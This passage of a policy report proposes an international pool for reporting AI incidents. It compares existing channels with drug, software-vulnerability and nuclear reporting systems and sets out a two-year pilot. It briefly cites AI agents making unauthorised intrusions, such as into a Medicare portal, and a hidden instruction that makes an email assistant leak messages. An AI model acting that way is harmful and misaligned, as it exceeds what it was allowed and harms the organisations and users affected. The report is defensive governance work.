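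On 9 November, a partly overlapping group signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which commits governments, researchers and developers to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning. It is much weaker on a shared mechanism, since the signatories only see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, which would help a state relying on those results see what a test covered.

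The first list of governments, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), consisted of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, but Singapore had not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face signed. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The declaration therefore has the support of some developers that Wong's proposal does not mention, but it lacks a mechanism like the one he outlines.

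### The channels that already exist

The United States and China agreed in September on a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House prefers the term "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a notification system for incidents that could threaten national security, and later said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But the public statements covered in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi planned to discuss the matter at a summit on 18 and 19 November.

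The channel could help the two countries themselves. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by accident, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that it was not an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on this danger. But calls on such a channel may go unanswered. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

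The two governments may also have little to send each other. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin argue in Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* that no American federal law requires developers to report safety incidents. China has stronger powers over its companies but divides those powers among several agencies, and many of its best technical experts work in private institutes that cannot demand a company's logs. Even if the two governments shared many reports, this would not help a relying state, because neither has promised to tell anyone else. A wrong dose for a child in Country A is also unlikely to count as a threat to American or Chinese national security.

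The evaluating institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members have run joint tests, one of them in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. The Paris signatories want the network to help make evaluation methods and results more comparable and easier for other countries to use. That work covers tests but not harm after release. Still, the network could rerun a reported fault in several languages and share the results with the pool, which no other candidate can do.

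The OECD has more of the reporting tools a shared pool needs than any other organization. Besides its reporting form and incident monitor, it runs a framework through which developers of advanced AI publish reports on how they manage risk. The series that begins with *Inside AI risk management* describes this framework. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann has named coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most important safety infrastructure to build now. But the developers' reports describe how they manage risk, not individual cases of harm, and the monitor relies on press coverage.

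Some governments deal directly with developers. In October, Singapore signed an agreement with Anthropic on technical exchanges about model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. The agreement gives Singapore no priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI is working with Australia on a formal procedure for reporting incidents. Such agreements are quick to make, and a small state with a large technology sector can probably get one, but a poorer country may not get a meeting. If ten countries each dealt with the same five developers, they would also need 50 agreements, possibly with 50 definitions of an incident.

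| Arrangement | State of play in mid-November 2026 | What it covers | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's pilot | Proposed | Serious failures and near misses, including those that users encounter | Participating countries; access for developers and the public is undecided |
| Paris Declaration | Signed, not binding | Evaluation results; serious cyber and control incidents | Everyone, for non-sensitive results; the circle for incidents is undecided |
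| US–China channel | Agreed, details not public | Serious incidents involving either side's models | The two governments |
| Network of institutes | Working | Test methods and results | Member institutes, and everyone for what they publish |
| OECD | Working | Incidents in the press; companies' reports on managing risk | Everyone |
| Singapore and Anthropic | Signed | Evaluation, testing standards, incident response | The two parties |

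None of these would have given the neighbouring country in the paracetamol case a right to hear about the fault in Language L.

### Where software and nuclear safety fit better

Drug monitoring is a poor model for handling an AI agent that is breaking into computers now. UMC asks members for reports every quarter, and its signals can take months. Software security has had to be faster. A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the product's maker and agrees to stay silent for a limited time while the company writes a fix. CERT/CC, an American coordination centre, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days for a fix and, if the company meets that deadline, another 30 for users to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero allows the company only seven days.

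In software vulnerability reporting, the deadline keeps a company from withholding bad news, and the delay keeps attackers from reading about a flaw before anyone can repair it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has named this system as a model for AI incidents. It would suit a flaw such as a hidden instruction that makes an email assistant leak messages. But the victim of a break-in needs to know straight away, so an AI pool would have to delay only public disclosure and tell the affected state immediately. The delay also makes sense only if a fix is coming. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot repair the copies on other people's computers, so waiting 90 days only leaves their users uninformed for longer.

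Nuclear power also resembles frontier AI in having few operators and rare incidents, each of which offers a lot to learn. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency jointly run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which receives fewer than 100 reports a year from about 30 countries. In each country a coordinator, usually at the regulator, chooses events that may matter to plants elsewhere and sends an analysis of what happened, why, and what the plant changed. Only participants can read the reports, but the agencies regularly publish a summary of the lessons. Emergencies are reported separately. Under a treaty adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, a state must immediately notify any country that a radioactive release might reach.

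The numbers for AI agents are similar. The Mitiga executive's estimate of roughly 30 disclosures in four months works out at about 90 a year, few enough for people to read them all without disproportionality analysis. But there may be thousands of small cases involving wrong doses, rejected benefit claims and bad legal advice, and only statistics will reveal their pattern. An AI pool therefore needs both an alert service that works more like the nuclear and software systems and a database of case reports that works like VigiBase. The same staff could run both.

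Copying the nuclear system's membership would be a mistake. Its participants are mostly countries that have reactors, and an AI equivalent made up of countries with large developers would leave out every state that relies on those developers but has none of its own.

### Host, members and terms

A UN agency would be the most legitimate host because every country could belong, but it would be slow to start. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it began work in 1957, even with the support of both superpowers. The OECD could start sooner, but most of its 38 members are rich and China is not a member. The network of institutes has the technical skill but lacks experience collecting reports from clinics and banks.

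For a pilot, a small foundation in a willing country seems the best choice. It could use the OECD's form and ask the institutes to try to reproduce faults. The host could be home to AI companies, as Uppsala was home to Pharmacia, a large drug company, in 1978. But the governing board should be independent of the industry, with members appointed by the participating governments and perhaps the OECD, and no seats for developers. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it made the proposal. It would have to answer questions about its ties to the companies, since Anthropic has just opened an office there and OpenAI has committed $300 million, presumably in Singapore dollars.

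Ten members would be enough to start. One workable group is Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Kenya, Norway, Sierra Leone, Singapore, South Africa and Switzerland. All ten have endorsed the September call, although none has agreed to a pilot. French is an official language in three of them, so the pool could check whether a fault in French appears in more than one country. Including Kenya and Sierra Leone would test whether the pool works for governments with fewer staff, which is a large part of its purpose.

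Joining should be voluntary, as Wong suggests, but members should have duties. Each would name two people who can receive an alert, send every report that meets the agreed criteria, and protect the information it receives. A member with nothing to report would confirm this every quarter, to distinguish it from a country where nobody is collecting reports. A member that sent neither reports nor confirmations for six months would first get help. If that failed, it would lose the right to search the database. It would still receive warnings about harm on its own territory, because its citizens should not suffer for their government's failure to report.

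The pool would cost a modest $1.5 million a year, covering eight staff at $150,000 each and $300,000 for secure systems. If ten countries shared this equally, each would pay $150,000. Delo gives the annual budget of the main American testing centre as $15 million and that of the UK's AISI as almost $90 million. Richer members should pay more, but no government should pay more than about a fifth, so that the pool doesn't depend on a single funder. In April 2025, the American government contract for the public list that assigns software flaws their common numbers came within hours of lapsing, and security teams around the world discovered how much they depended on one payer.

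Access could follow the three tiers described earlier, for the public, the authorities and the investigators. In return for their reports, members would get warnings from other members, a searchable database, and test questions they could try on their own local products the same day. Developers would also benefit, because they could send one report in one format to one address instead of looking up ten ministries. Lehane has said that common standards would be good for everyone.

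### Reasons it might not work

Countries that host the largest AI developers may refuse to share incident reports. The American government can talk to China directly and gains little from telling Kenya about an embarrassing failure at an American company. But the pool doesn't need reports from the American government if the companies send their own. According to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency*, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome laws requiring them to report data breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was voluntary at the time. Member countries can put this requirement in their own laws and in contracts for public services.

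This reply fails if the US government tells a company to keep quiet for security reasons. It may also become less relevant if the United States builds its own system. In November Emil Michael, the deputy head of the American task force, described progress on national standards for developers to report security incidents, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*. If the United States collects good reports but shares none, countries that rely on it will be no better off than they are now. Members should therefore ask for a clause that lets a developer notify the affected country and the US government at the same time.

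A related worry is that a few developers hold most of the evidence, and two of the largest, Google and Meta, have not signed the Paris Declaration. This is a serious problem for intrusions by agents, because the victims may not notice them, as seems to have happened in the Medicare portal case. It is less serious for bad advice, which a hospital can discover and anyone with the app can reproduce. A pool without developers would still be useful for bad advice, though its members would find it harder to identify the version at fault or estimate how many people were affected.

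Reports could also expose weaknesses in AI models and in the ministries that agents have broken into. Because the pool could become a target, investigators should keep working attack methods out of it and hold them themselves. Fear of embarrassment may discourage reporting more than security concerns do. OpenAI lets organisations affected by incidents it finds in its review decide whether to be named publicly, and the pool could do the same for government departments. Other members don't need a department's name to protect themselves if they know that an agent entered a health portal through a certain kind of fault.

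Critics worry most that voluntary schemes don't get used. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said of the Paris Declaration that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up. The under-reporting of drug side effects partly supports him, but the reports that did arrive, together with those that manufacturers had to send, were enough to build VigiBase. Countries can probably join an AI incident pool voluntarily while national law requires companies to report. A pilot can begin before those laws exist, provided it measures how much goes unreported.

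### A two-year pilot

The pilot could begin with the easiest test, whether a message reaches the right person, and then add harder tasks.

| Stage | Participants | What they exchange | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3: drills | Ten governments and any willing developers | Contact details and one unannounced test message per country each month | 27 of 30 messages reach someone who can act within 24 hours |
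| Months 4–9: alerts | The same | Unauthorised actions by AI agents against outside systems, including near misses | Half of the affected states hear within three days of discovery |
| Months 10–18: case reports | Hospitals, clinics and public agencies join | Suspected harm from AI in health advice and public services | At least one member finds a fault at home because of another's report |
| Months 19–24: review | Outside reviewers | A comparison of the pool with incidents known from other sources | Members decide whether to expand, change or close the pool |

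The drills cost almost nothing and don't require an incident or a law. They would have exposed the weakness in the Medicare case, where a warning went to a public mailbox. Even if all 30 messages succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 10% by the rule of 3, so the drills should continue after the third month.

An alert would need the four compulsory fields of the minimum case report (an affected party, a reporter, a suspected system and a suspected harm) and four more:

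- the date of discovery
- the countries known to be affected
- whether the harm is still going on
- someone who can answer questions at any hour

The pool would give each alert a number, and every later message about the case would include that number. "Discovery" should mean the moment an employee or a monitoring system first identified the event as a possible incident. Otherwise, a company could count from the day its lawyers finished their review. The outside reviewers could check a sample of these dates against the developers' records.

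| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Whoever discovers the incident tells the affected state | 24 hours after discovery if the harm is continuing, otherwise 72 hours |
| The affected state sends the pool an alert without private details | 3 days after it hears |
| Other members check their own products or systems | 10 days after the alert |
| The developer or deployer sends its analysis | 60 days after discovery |
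| The pool publishes a summary without working methods of attack | 90 days after discovery |

If the affected state is not a member, the pool's staff should find the right office there and pass on the notice. The summary should come sooner than 90 days if users can protect themselves, as the parents in the paracetamol case could.

If OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion on, say, 20 August, Australia would have learned of it by 23 August under these deadlines instead of on 10 September, and the other nine members by 26 August. The main measure of success should be the number of days from discovery to notice in the affected state, which in this example would be 21 without the deadlines. The pool should separately record the time from the event to its discovery, because a developer that rarely searches its logs could meet every reporting deadline but still report incidents months after they happened.

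With so few incidents, the pilot's results will be uncertain. If it handles 12 incidents and every notice arrives on time, the true share of late notices could still be as high as 22% (1 − 0.05^(1/12)). The reviewers should therefore read each case as well as calculate averages.

Member countries can also estimate how many incidents are missing from the pool. Suppose the pool holds 30 incidents from these countries, and press databases and company disclosures contain 20 that meet the same criteria. If 6 of those 20 are also in the pool, its coverage is 30%. If the pool covers the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100. This estimate is probably too low, because well-publicised incidents are probably also more likely to reach the pool. Members should agree in advance how they will respond to the result. If, after two years, the pool includes less than, say, a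 quarter of the incidents found in press databases and company disclosures, they should make reporting a legal duty at home before inviting more countries to join.
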